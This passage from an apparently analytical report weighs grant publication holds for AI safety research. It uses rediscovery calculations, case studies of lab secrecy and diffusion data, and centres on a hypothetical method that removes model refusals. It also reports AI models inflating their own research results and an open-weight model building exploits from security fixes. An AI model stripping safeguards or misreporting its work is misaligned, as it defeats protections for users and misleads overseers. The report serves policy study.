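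The 2014 funding pause and the 2025 suspension would be better tests because each stopped particular kinds of experiment. No published study seems to have followed the scientists whose projects stopped, so it is unclear how many changed subject, moved abroad or left research.

### What researchers keep to themselves

Researchers censor themselves when they hold back an idea or result without being ordered to. Reppy (2003), in *Regulating Biotechnology in the Age of Homeland Security*, used the term self-censorship for the journal editors' 2003 agreement on dangerous papers. An editor's refusal can at least be counted because a manuscript exists, but there is no such record when a researcher quietly decides against a project.

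Isolated researchers may work on different topics from their peers elsewhere, as Soviet mathematicians did. For seventy years the Soviet government controlled, with varying strictness, which scientists could write to Western colleagues, travel or publish abroad. By the late 1980s, Soviet and American mathematicians concentrated on very different fields and almost never wrote papers together, according to research by Borjas and Doran that Williams summarises. Different teachers and state priorities must also have shaped what they studied, and the Soviet controls were far harsher than any grant clause.

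The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, had the opposite worry, that working in public made its researchers censor themselves. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them. MIRI worked on the basic theory of how to make advanced AI safe, and its researchers feared that their ideas might also help someone build more powerful systems. They could seldom tell where a basic insight would lead, so they tended to "flinch away" from whole lines of thought, according to MIRI's *2018 update* (2018).

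Under MIRI's new policy, researchers could tell colleagues about an idea immediately, and its safety was judged only before wider release. Staff reported that they thought more freely in closed rooms and retreats, where everyone understood that ideas would stay private. A funder's clause could give a team the same freedom if it restricted only what left the project. However, MIRI's evidence came from researchers' reports about their own thinking, and a few days in a closed room without other duties might have helped them think even without the promise of privacy.

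MIRI expected this freedom to make it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get useful feedback from outside, collaborate, and persuade donors that its work deserved support. In 2017 it had set a goal of hiring ten new research staff in 2018 and 2019. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reported three hires so far and predicted six to eight by the end of 2019. Secrecy may have put some people off, but so may the need to work in Berkeley on an unusual research programme.

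MIRI's leaders later judged that their research efforts had failed, and in 2024 MIRI turned towards policy and public outreach. An open institute might have failed at the same problem, and outsiders can't easily judge how much secrecy contributed because they never saw most of the work. MIRI also chose its secrecy policy itself, and new staff knew about it when they joined, whereas a funder's clause would apply to some people who don't share the funder's worries.

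Unclear limits on sharing information can affect conversations even with outsiders an organisation has invited in. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had broken clear policies on sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that one of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company had given his communication with METR as the reason. METR is a non-profit that OpenAI had itself asked to investigate an incident involving its AI agents. The three feared the company's handling of the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI denied firing them for speaking out.

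Researchers who aren't sure what they may share have a reason to say less. An employer's confidentiality rules cover much more than a grant clause would, but a funder can create the same uncertainty with a phrase like "raises safety concerns". The funder could reduce that uncertainty by also listing what the team may always discuss, such as published work, the project's general aim and failed experiments that reveal no hazardous method.

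### Google DeepMind's longer holds

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made publication harder, citing seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Generative AI papers that the company considered strategic reportedly had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing.

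Some staff disliked the change. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one researcher who could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers now. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, in 2017. A former researcher complained that the company had come to care more about products than about publishing results for the public good, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

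DeepMind has since found it harder to keep people. In the second quarter of 2023 it hired about twelve researchers and advanced engineers for every one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two. Nolan (2026) reports these figures in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, citing Zeki Data, a company that tracks such moves through public information. Zeki said the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules and that the rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions.

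The rules may have contributed but are unlikely to be the main cause. Five current and former employees told Nolan that people were leaving because of generous offers elsewhere, frustration over Google's position in the AI race, low morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that other employees publicly said they had resigned over Google's deal with the Pentagon. DeepMind had also focused more tightly on its commercial Gemini models, so some researchers lost freedom over what they studied as well as what they published.

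Where people went also doesn't fit well with the idea that they left to escape secrecy. Of those who had left in the previous twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, neither of which publishes full details of how it builds its strongest models. Some may have expected more freedom to publish safety research there, but anyone who cared most about open science had better options.

### Pay, mission and shared responsibility

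Restricted work can evidently attract good people. By Zeki's count, Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year since 2022, and OpenAI's by about 97%, though both started small. Both companies offer high pay and a lot of computing power. MIRI, which had less of either, appealed to candidates' sense of mission and promised that they wouldn't have to write grant proposals. Even defence laboratories that require a security clearance find willing scientists.

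A university grant can only partly compensate researchers for publication conditions. Suppose £120,000 of a £200,000 grant pays salaries. A 20% premium on those salaries would cost £24,000, but university pay scales may prevent the team from receiving it. The funder could instead spend the money on computing, or on a few more months of funding for a student whose paper is delayed. The extra months would help the student, who suffers most from the delay and usually didn't sign the agreement.

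Some researchers may welcome a reviewer. The hypothetical team has to decide whether to publish a recipe that could help criminals, and its members may know very little about crime. If they publish and someone misuses the recipe, they will get the blame. An outside review would give them expert advice and let them share responsibility for the decision. Scientists sometimes accept outside control of dangerous work, and in one survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators said select agents should be regulated. But many respondents worried that an accidental violation would damage their careers, so a funder that wants candid reports should promise not to punish honest mistakes.

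A publication clause could improve the applicant pool by attracting careful people and putting off careless ones. It could also attract people who don't much care whether anyone reads their work. Both effects are plausible, and surveys of biologists can't show which is more common among AI safety researchers.

### How a funder could measure the effect

Nobody seems to have measured how AI researchers respond to publication terms in a grant. A funder could start with a survey like Sauermann and Roach's. For example, the funder could ask alignment researchers whether they would prefer £200,000 with no conditions or £250,000 with a sixty-day hold, then vary the sums and terms. The survey would be cheap and show roughly how much extra funding would make up for each condition, but people may choose differently when real money is at stake.

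A stronger test would use a real call for proposals:

1. The funder invites researchers to outline two projects each, before they see the publication terms.
2. It randomly assigns each university to one of three versions of the terms: free publication, a sixty-day review with a right of appeal, or a veto.
3. Researchers see their terms and choose which project to develop, or withdraw.
4. Experts who don't know the terms score every outline and full proposal for quality, for value to safety, and for the likelihood of a hazardous result.
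5. A year into the grants, the researchers report how many people outside the team they have talked to about unpublished results.

The third step would show who withdraws and whether those who remain avoid their more hazardous idea. Since everyone outlines two projects beforehand, the funder could compare the project each researcher chose with the one they passed over, much as Stern compared offers to the same person. The scores from the fourth step would show whether the terms had put off the best applicants, or had steered people away from valuable safety work as well as hazardous work. The last step is the weakest, because people forget conversations and may not admit to ones that the terms forbid.

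If 10% of invited researchers submit a full proposal under free publication, the experiment would need about 430 invitations for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 5%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall to 7.5% would take about 2,000 for each. Assigning whole universities would raise these numbers further, because colleagues tend to behave alike, but assigning individuals would mean offering different terms to people who work together. Several funders could pool their calls to reach the necessary size. They could also drop the version with a veto, which many universities would refuse anyway, and need a third fewer invitations.

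## How long withholding a result delays the spread of AI capability

A funder that sets a publication condition hopes to delay the spread of AI capability, but the condition burdens researchers whether or not it works. The length of the delay depends mostly on people the grant doesn't bind, since another laboratory might find the same result next week, or nobody might look for it for years.

### What publication changes for attackers and defenders

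Shevlane and Dafoe judge whether publishing a result makes misuse more likely by asking whether attackers would have the knowledge anyway, whether they could understand and use it, whether it would be enough to cause harm, and whether defenders could respond.

Attackers may discover a result independently or get it from one another, so one skilled group can supply many weaker ones. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against looking only at the most capable attacker. An intelligence service could perhaps find the hypothetical team's edit on its own, but the funder also has to consider fraudsters who couldn't.

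Part of the team's result is already common knowledge. According to the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, people who have a model's weights can often easily undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. The team's paper would add a cheaper method and the unexpected gain in reasoning, so a reviewer should judge only those additions.

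The paper would be fairly easy to absorb, because it is short and a chatbot could explain it. It is more doubtful that the paper contains everything an attacker needs, as a publication does in the extreme case. The edit only removes the model's refusals, so a criminal who uses it still depends on how much the model knows about the crime.

Defenders gain from a paper if it alerts them to a danger they didn't know about or helps them find a fix. Shevlane and Dafoe also ask how many more people would work on the problem after publication, whether the weakness is superficial or built into the system, and how hard it would be to distribute a fix. If the weakness comes from how models are currently trained, developers may have no fix to distribute.

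Their claim about the "Goldilocks zone" follows from comparing the chance *a* that a group could apply a published result with the chance *d* that it would have found the result anyway. Publication raises the group's chance of having a usable result by roughly *a* − *d*. With invented numbers, a clumsy fraudster with a 5% chance of applying the method and no chance of finding it gains 5 percentage points. A competent criminal group with chances of 80% and 10% gains 70 points, and a leading AI company with chances of 100% and 90% gains only 10.

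The zone depends on the kind of knowledge. In what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Einstein case", only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery. Even very strong groups then gain a lot from reading about it. Ready-made attack code extends the zone down to "script kiddies", people who run hacking tools they couldn't write. The team's recipe falls between these cases, and their edited model is close to ready-made code.

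They also advise researchers to assess a line of work instead of a single paper. Some people thought GPT-2 was harmless because its output was hard to steer, but users could soon steer later models with inputs such as a headline. A reviewer who clears the team's edit because it works only on small models could be making the same mistake.

### Why software flaws are a poor guide

Shevlane and Dafoe doubt the comparison with software flaws mainly because many AI misuses have no quick repair. They found a similar problem in locks. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible for following the habits of a field where repairs are cheap.

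Some AI researchers hoped that detection could replace repair, since a model that writes fake news can also help to recognise it. The paper that introduced Grover, a fake-news model, tested this idea. Once the articles its detector caught were filtered out, the rest were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many new examples. Detection can also be impractical. For example, catching cloned voices on the telephone might require monitoring everyone's calls.

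Defenders may also be the most likely to discover a result on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that Facebook employs many AI researchers and invests heavily in preventing misuse of its platform. Such a company learns less from a paper than a small criminal group does, which weakens the case for publishing.

The lessons from software have since become less reliable even for software. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), on security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model identified the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

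A repair can therefore reveal what a funder is withholding. If the team confidentially sends its recipe to the developer of an open-weight model and the developer releases repaired weights, an attacker might learn something by comparing the new weights with the old ones. The funder should ask developers to get repairs to users before describing them.

### A rediscovery calculation

The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose ten other groups might find the team's result, each at a rate of 0.3 a year, so that one group working alone would need a little over three years on average. If the groups work independently and their rates stay constant, the rates add up to 3 a year, and the expected wait until one of them succeeds is

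$$E[T] = \frac{1}{n\lambda} = \frac{1}{10 \times 0.3}\ \text{years} = 4\ \text{months}$$

where *n* is the number of groups and λ is each group's yearly rate. If AI assistance doubles the rate to 0.6, the expected wait falls to two months.

The wait could easily be much shorter or longer than the average. The chance that at least one group finds the result within time *t* is $1 - e^{-n\lambda t}$. For a sixty-day hold, this gives a 39% chance that another group finds the result before the hold ends, or 63% if AI doubles the rate.

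If the other group publishes at once, a hold delays the spread of the result by less than its stated length:

| Length of the hold | Average delay at the original rate | Average delay if AI doubles the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sixty days | 47 days | 38 days |
| Six months | 95 days | 58 days |
| No end date | 122 days | 61 days |

At the original rate, a permanent veto would delay the spread of a capability only about four weeks longer than a six-month hold, and at the doubled rate, three days longer. A funder that believed these numbers would have little reason to press a university to accept a veto.

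In practice nobody knows the rate, and this uncertainty raises the expected delay. If the combined rate is equally likely to be 1 or 5 a year, the average rate is still 3, but the expected delay is 7.2 months instead of 4, because a rate of 1 a year means an average wait of 12 months. The funder gains most from withholding results that few others are looking for.

The delay is also shorter because research groups read the same papers and use the same AI tools, so if one has just made a discovery, others are probably close. But a group that finds the result may keep it secret. If half of the ten groups are companies that would never publish, the public waits eight months on average, though the first group still finds the result after four. The eight-month figure matters to a funder worried about petty crime, and the four-month figure to one worried about rival companies.

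### A clause binds only the funder's grantees

All ten groups in the example were free to publish. If some of them had accepted the same funder's clause and would also withhold the result, the average delay would be five months with two such groups, eight months with five, about twenty months with eight (roughly NIH's coverage of basic biology), and forty months with nine.

Each additional group therefore adds more to the delay than the one before, and a small funder can cause very little delay. Its clause also has no effect when another group makes the discovery first. If the funder supports one of eleven equally good groups, its grantee comes first about one time in eleven, so the four-month delay averages eleven days across all such discoveries.

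Several funders could cover more laboratories by adopting the same clause, but they would still miss those in countries where none of them gives grants.

### Secret patents in the Second World War

A government can bind far more people. *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (Gross, 2019) studied about 11,200 US patent applications that the Patent Office ordered inventors to keep secret during World War II. Each order stopped examination of the application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention or filing for a patent abroad. Most orders covered fields that mattered to the war, including radar, electronics and synthetic materials, and the Office lifted nearly all of them together when the war ended.

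That common end date allows a comparison of long and short secrecy, because an invention from 1940 could have stayed secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months. *Fact of the Week* (2019), from the US technology policy think tank ITIF, reports that secret patents filed in 1945 received 15% more citations than those filed in 1940. Citations from later patents are a rough measure of how much other inventors built on an idea. Some of the gap may reflect differences between the two years' inventions.

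Gross concludes that secrecy kept the affected technology out of the public domain and appears to have reduced and delayed follow-on invention. A later version of the study, *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross 2022), reports that firms that had received orders moved their patenting away from the affected fields, and that this shift outlasted the orders, continuing until at least 1960. A six-month hold on a paper might likewise discourage a line of research for much longer than six months, which a funder would welcome if the research produced better ways to strip safeguards.

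The comparison with AI grants is loose. Patent Office orders had the force of law and could reach anyone who applied for a US patent, while a funder can bind only its grantees. The orders also withheld patent rights, so some firms may have stopped building on their inventions because they couldn't protect them, rather than because other inventors lacked information. American patent records also don't show what enemy engineers found by themselves, and several countries had developed radar independently before the war. An enemy that learned of a secret invention would still have needed factories and materials to use it, while the team's method requires neither.

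### How far open-weight models lag

The time that open-weight developers take to match the best closed models gives a more recent measure of diffusion. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before each major open-weight release a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

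The lag also grows between open-weight releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 29 days later it was 93 days behind because no better open-weight model had appeared. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

The lag is longer for some abilities. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, found that GLM-5.3 scored about as well on hacking as the best closed models of six to seven months before. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute had reported a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On short hacking tasks, the earlier GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months before it, but on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months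 older. The Institute cautioned that its results didn't predict whether open-weight developers would match the latest jumps in ability, such as Claude Mythos Preview's.

The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests, but by eight to ten months on tests with unpublished questions. Developers may tune their models to public questions, deliberately or not, so the shorter figures probably understate the lag.

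None of these figures directly measures the effect of secrecy. Leading companies already withhold their weights and many of their methods, but they also have more money and computing power than their rivals, and the lag reflects all of these advantages. This suggests that a funder with much weaker secrecy shouldn't expect to hold back a broad ability for years. A single unusual method might stay secret longer, because rivals can match a model's overall score without discovering it. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores in private well before they released a model, in which case the true lag is longer.

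### When others reproduce an unpublished method

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. The company said it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying things and receiving rewards, but it didn't publish the details of its method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind, with its weights and a paper on how it was trained. By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes it as a rival to o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

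DeepSeek's method may have differed from OpenAI's, and no outsider can compare the two. The difference hardly matters for the spread of capability, because once DeepSeek published, anyone could read a method that worked. The students who copied GPT-2 had an easier job, since OpenAI had already published a paper on the model.

In both cases, the people who caught up knew that the result was possible. DeepSeek could try o1 and see that long reasoning worked, which made the search much less risky. Only the hypothetical team knows that a cheap edit can remove refusals and improve reasoning at the same time. Other groups have no special reason to look for such an edit if the team says nothing, but they would have one if a company started selling a model that uses the finding. The rate of 0.3 in the example would then probably rise.

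These cases are also a biased sample, because outsiders learn about a secret method when somebody reproduces it but can't list the methods that companies have kept secret. Some of those may have stayed secret for years.

### Can AI systems rediscover a withheld method?

The calculation assumed that AI assistance could double the rate of discovery. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test by Epoch AI of whether AI systems can reinvent a method they haven't seen. The method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), comes from a recent paper by human researchers and trains a model to learn from its earlier mistakes.

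Epoch AI gave two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a strong training method as a starting point and asked each to invent a better one. Neither model had encountered SDPO in its training. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time for experiments and no internet access, and had to work alone from the idea to the analysis.

Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the improvement that SDPO had brought. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of it, or 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from earlier published methods. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their reports made the results look better than they were.

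Newer models that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper did better but didn't match its result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but abandoned it after several experiments gave poor results. Fable 5 also fell short of the original result when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. Publication alone wasn't enough for these models to match the result, and weak groups that rely on AI tools may also struggle to apply a difficult paper.

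*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two case studies in which agents received the central question of an unpublished paper and the paper's human authors judged the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results.

A withheld result in AI safety could be easier to rediscover than SDPO, because AI agents do best when success is easy to check, and it is very easy to check whether a model still refuses dangerous requests. An agent could try thousands of small edits overnight and keep the ones that worked. The tests also covered only three research problems, and AI models have improved since.

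More importantly, they left out human researchers, who in real laboratories would choose the ideas and catch inflated results. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times on a task with a clear measure of success. Another METR assessment, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

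A doubled rate is therefore a reasonable guess for a well-equipped laboratory. It is probably too high for a university group with older models and few processors. The general rate of progress also differs somewhat from the rate at which people discover one particular result.

### Routes that bypass papers

People can carry a method to another organisation without publishing anything. Several of the researchers behind Meta's first Llama model left in 2023 to start or join the French company Mistral, which released its own open-weight model within months. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on chips and AI, calls their departure an "exodus". Staff who move may be bound by confidentiality, but they still remember which experiments failed, and that knowledge alone saves a new team a great deal of time. The departures from Google DeepMind must have spread some of its unpublished knowledge in the same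 way.

The hypothetical team has the same problem on a smaller scale. A doctoral student who joins an AI company after the grant ends will remember an edit that fits on a few pages. The student may keep the promise not to describe it but still steer new colleagues towards the right experiments, perhaps without noticing.

Each approved recipient who might leak the result counts as an additional group in the rediscovery calculation. Suppose the team sends its recipe to twenty recipients, and each leaks it at a rate of 0.05 a year. Together they raise the combined rate from 3 to 4 a year, and the expected delay falls from four months to three. With a hundred equally careful recipients, it would fall to six weeks. These numbers are also invented, but each added recipient does shorten the expected delay, which gives a funder a reason to keep the list short.

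Rivals can also train a model to imitate another model's answers, a technique known as distillation. If a company uses a withheld method in a product, anyone who buys access can collect its answers. A funder can prevent this only if nobody uses the method in public, which defeats much of the purpose of sharing it with developers. Distillation is less of a threat to the method itself, because a model's answers don't reveal how its developer edited the weights.

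### Who has the computing power to use an idea

Most readers can't use some published ideas because they require enormous computing power. Epoch AI estimates, very tentatively, that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-5. Few organisations could afford to repeat that. Computing power is also concentrated geographically. The United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

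However, the barrier doesn't last long. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that appeared less than six months after GPT-5, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index against GPT-5's 150. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5's developers used about an eleventh as much computation as GPT-5's. Export controls slow Chinese companies down, but Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest smugglers brought $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia.

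Using a trained model costs much less than building one. The AI Security Institute estimated that one long run of its simulated network attack cost about $85 with a leading closed model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

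A funder should therefore ask how much computation it takes to use a result before deciding whether to withhold it. If the team had found a better way to train very large models, only a few companies could use it soon, and those companies employ the people most likely to find it anyway, so withholding it would gain little time. The edit that removes refusals takes little computation, so thousands of people who could never have found it could apply it the day it was published. Withholding the edit could do more good, but the low computing requirement also makes it easier for others to find, since any student with a rented processor can search for it.

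## What withholding costs safety research, and how the two delays compare

A publication condition delays safety researchers as well as attackers and rival companies. Safety researchers may well wait longer, since fewer groups work on safety and most of them have less computing power. A funder therefore needs to estimate both delays and roughly how much a month of each matters.

### How safety work depends on publication

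A company that finds a cheaper way to train its models profits from it even if it keeps the method secret. But a safety method protects only the users of systems whose developers have adopted it. If only one company in five knows how to keep its models' refusals intact, a criminal can use a model from one of the other four. Secrecy therefore destroys more of the value of a safety result than of a capability result.

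Publication also exposes safety methods to criticism. Suppose the team proposes a repair for the weakness it found and tests it on two small models. An outsider might notice that a slightly different edit defeats the repair, or that it fails on a larger model. If nobody outside sees the work, the team may not learn of the flaw until an attacker exploits it. Publication doesn't guarantee outside checking, as Navaie's review of ten alignment papers suggests, but withholding the paper nearly rules it out.

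A warning is useful even without a fix. A hospital that learns a model's refusals are easy to remove can keep a person in charge of important decisions. A few sentences would be enough to warn the hospital, but it would not be on any list of approved recipients.

A restricted channel works fairly well for getting a method to developers, because they are few and easy to identify. It is much worse for getting criticism, since the most useful critic may be someone who wasn't considered for an invitation.

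### Bostrom's analysis of openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished several kinds of openness that people had tended to discuss together. An AI project can be open about its science and code, data, safety techniques, capabilities or goals, and each kind has different consequences.

Bostrom's main argument against openness about science and code is that it would make the race to build very advanced AI closer. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so the leader's advantage shrinks. Suppose the leader needs six months to build and test controls after the rest of the system works. A developer with a year's lead can take that time and stay ahead, but if one with a two-month lead did so, a less careful rival would overtake it. A close race also discourages safety measures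 that make a system slower or less capable.

Openness might also leave less time to prepare. Bostrom expected safety work to be fairly open anyway, so greater openness across AI research would speed up other work more than safety work.

On the other side, secrecy keeps outside experts from making a system safer or more capable. Bostrom suggests that safety could lose more, because developers get plenty of objective feedback about what a system can do but can more easily deceive themselves about whether it is safe. Outsiders may also have less selfish motives and so be more inclined to work on safety, which benefits everyone, while a company's own staff have commercial reasons to work on performance. An unusually public-spirited group could use the same reasoning to justify keeping outsiders away, but Bostrom notes that most groups probably see themselves that way, and this applies to funders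 and their reviewers too.

Bostrom concludes that openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", provided it doesn't reveal too much else. That condition is hard for the hypothetical team to meet, because its warning about refusals and its gain in reasoning come from the same few pages.

A small model in Bostrom's notes also helps to explain why secrecy is hard on small groups. Each researcher has any particular idea at a rate of *r* a year, and a project needs *k* ideas. After *y* years, a lone researcher has had a given idea with probability *p*, and a group of *n* people has had it with probability *q*:

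$$p = 1 - e^{-ry}, \qquad q = 1 - e^{-nry}$$

The group is then $(q/p)^k$ times as likely as the lone researcher to have all the ideas it needs. Bostrom uses the model to ask who might build advanced AI first, and calls it too simple to be realistic. The model applies just as well to a safety problem. If *ry* is 0.1 and the group has ten people, the group is about 6.6 times as likely to have one idea but nearly 300 times as likely to have three. If other people publish two of the three, the group is again about 6.6 times as likely to have the rest. A student who works alone on a safety problem therefore depends on other people's papers much more than a large company does.

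When Bostrom wrote, the leading companies regularly presented their latest work at conferences. They now withhold many of their methods, so a university team that publishes a capability result may be giving it to companies that share little in return. This strengthens the case for withholding such results. But companies also withhold some safety findings, which weakens Bostrom's assumption that safety work will be open anyway and makes each published safety paper more valuable.

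Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung pose a more direct challenge. They argue that many alignment techniques raise the risk of misuse, which suggests that Bostrom's proviso often fails. Supporters of openness can reply that secrecy has a political drawback. In *Clopen AI*, an essay responding partly to Bostrom's work, Krakovna (2016) observed that many people are justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create advanced AI and determine its values. If funders restrict university research while companies carry on, they probably add a little to that concentration.

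### What lost access does to later research

Economists have measured what happens when scientists lose or regain access to earlier work. The case most like a temporary hold comes from the race between the company Celera and a public project to sequence the human genome.

Celera published a draft of the human genome in 2001. Anyone could look at the data, and academics could use it free for non-commercial research but couldn't redistribute it. A company that wanted to sell a product based on the data needed a licence. These limits ended for each gene when the public project sequenced it too, in 2002 or 2003. Celera's customers knew in advance that the limits were temporary.

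Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, followed the 1,682 genes that Celera had held for a time. From 2001 to 2009, scientists published an average of 1.2 papers on how each gene affects people's traits or health, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in 2001. By 2009, laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3% of Celera's genes and 5.4% of the others.

That comparison probably exaggerates the harm, because the public project had deliberately started with some genes of known medical importance. Williams therefore ran two further tests. The first followed the same genes over time, and research on them increased once Celera's restrictions ended. The second compared the Celera genes released in 2002 with those released in 2003, since scientists' earlier interest in a gene did not predict the year of its release. Together, the tests suggest that the restrictions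 reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%.

The genes released a year later caught up in the number of new papers per year, but not in accumulated knowledge. Williams could not rule out that an extra year of restriction set research back permanently by a year. This does not prove a permanent setback, but it suggests that a safety project held back for six months may stay six months behind. Capability projects may also stay behind, so lasting delays would add to both the benefits and the harms of withholding.

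Even academics seem to have avoided Celera's data, although the company's terms allowed them to use it. One scientist told Williams that she wasn't sure whether she could share the data with her own graduate students. A vague publication clause could likewise discourage research that the funder meant to allow.

The genome case differs from a funder's hold because Celera restricted the use of data that people could see, while a hold hides the result itself. Some scientists may have moved to other genes, in which case total research fell by less than 20 to 30%. Safety researchers who can't read a withheld paper will likewise work on something else, though perhaps something less useful.

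Researchers new to a subject gained most when DuPont relaxed its control over genetically engineered mice. The company held rights to two techniques for making them, called Cre-lox and Onco, and in 1998 and 1999 it agreed with NIH to ease its conditions for academics. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), researchers who had needed a costly licence and had to report to DuPont every year could now fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee instead.

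*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) compared 130 papers that introduced Cre-lox and Onco mice with 2,041 papers on mice that the agreements didn't affect. Scientists who use such a mouse normally cite the paper that introduced it, so citations give a rough count of later research. After a two-year adjustment period, yearly citations to the affected papers rose by 30% relative to the others, with an increase of 22% in the first three years and 43% after that.

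Citations by senior authors who had never cited the paper before rose by 38%, while the 13% rise among those who had cited it was not statistically significant. New keywords, a sign that research was going in new directions, rose by 26%. Murray, Aghion and colleagues also reported in the published version of the study (2016) that easier access didn't reduce the creation of new engineered mice.

A list of approved recipients is most likely to leave out newcomers, so the mouse study is a warning against sharing safety results only with established groups. The study is also somewhat encouraging, because cheap and predictable access greatly increased research even though researchers still had to sign a form to get the mice. If requests were answered within days, restricted release might therefore preserve much of the benefit of publication, especially for models and datasets. It might do less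 for a method, since the papers describing the mice had been public all along.

The First World War cut scientists off from far more than one company's mice or genes. Journals from enemy countries arrived late, organisers cancelled international conferences, and after the war Allied scientists boycotted colleagues from Germany and its allies. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) studied the effects using lists of university scientists and papers in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930. The share of citations to recent work from the opposing side fell by about 85%. Citations to its pre-war work did not fall in the same way, which suggests that scientists hadn't seen the newer papers, not that they refused to cite them.

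The study then compared fields that had relied on the best foreign research, such as American biochemistry, with fields that had relied on domestic research, such as American biology. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. The result held when Iaria and colleagues allowed for war deaths and left out chemists, many of whom had gone to work on weapons.

A funder that holds back a few papers for some months will do far less damage than this. However, scientists who had relied on the most-cited 1% of papers lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%. If reviewers tend to withhold the most surprising and powerful results, the average loss from a missing paper is a poor guide to the harm.

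All three studies support the view that lost access slows later research. They don't show that it slows safety research more than capability research, because none of them compared two kinds of work that a funder would value as differently as these.

### Can a funder tell safety results from capability results?

Much of the conflict would disappear if a funder could publish the safety results and withhold the rest. But the two are often hard to separate using safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks meant to measure some aspect of safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that, across dozens of models, scores on many of these benchmarks correlated closely with general capabilities. A developer could therefore present an ordinary improvement in ability as progress on safety, which is the practice the title refers to.

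A reviewer can make the test more informative by asking whether the safety score improved by more than would be expected from the gain in general ability. Suppose models that score 10 points higher on general tests usually score 8 points higher on a safety test. A method that adds 5 points of general ability and 4 points of safety only follows the usual pattern. If another method adds 1 point of ability and 12 of safety, the reviewer has a much better reason to treat it as a safety result.

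This would still be a rough way to sort papers. A strong correlation across many models doesn't prove that any particular method improves both scores. *Safetywashing* points out that a weak correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. It also doesn't show that a method is harmless, because an edit that removes refusals might leave general ability unchanged and still help criminals. The models in the study are also at least two years old, so the correlations may have changed.

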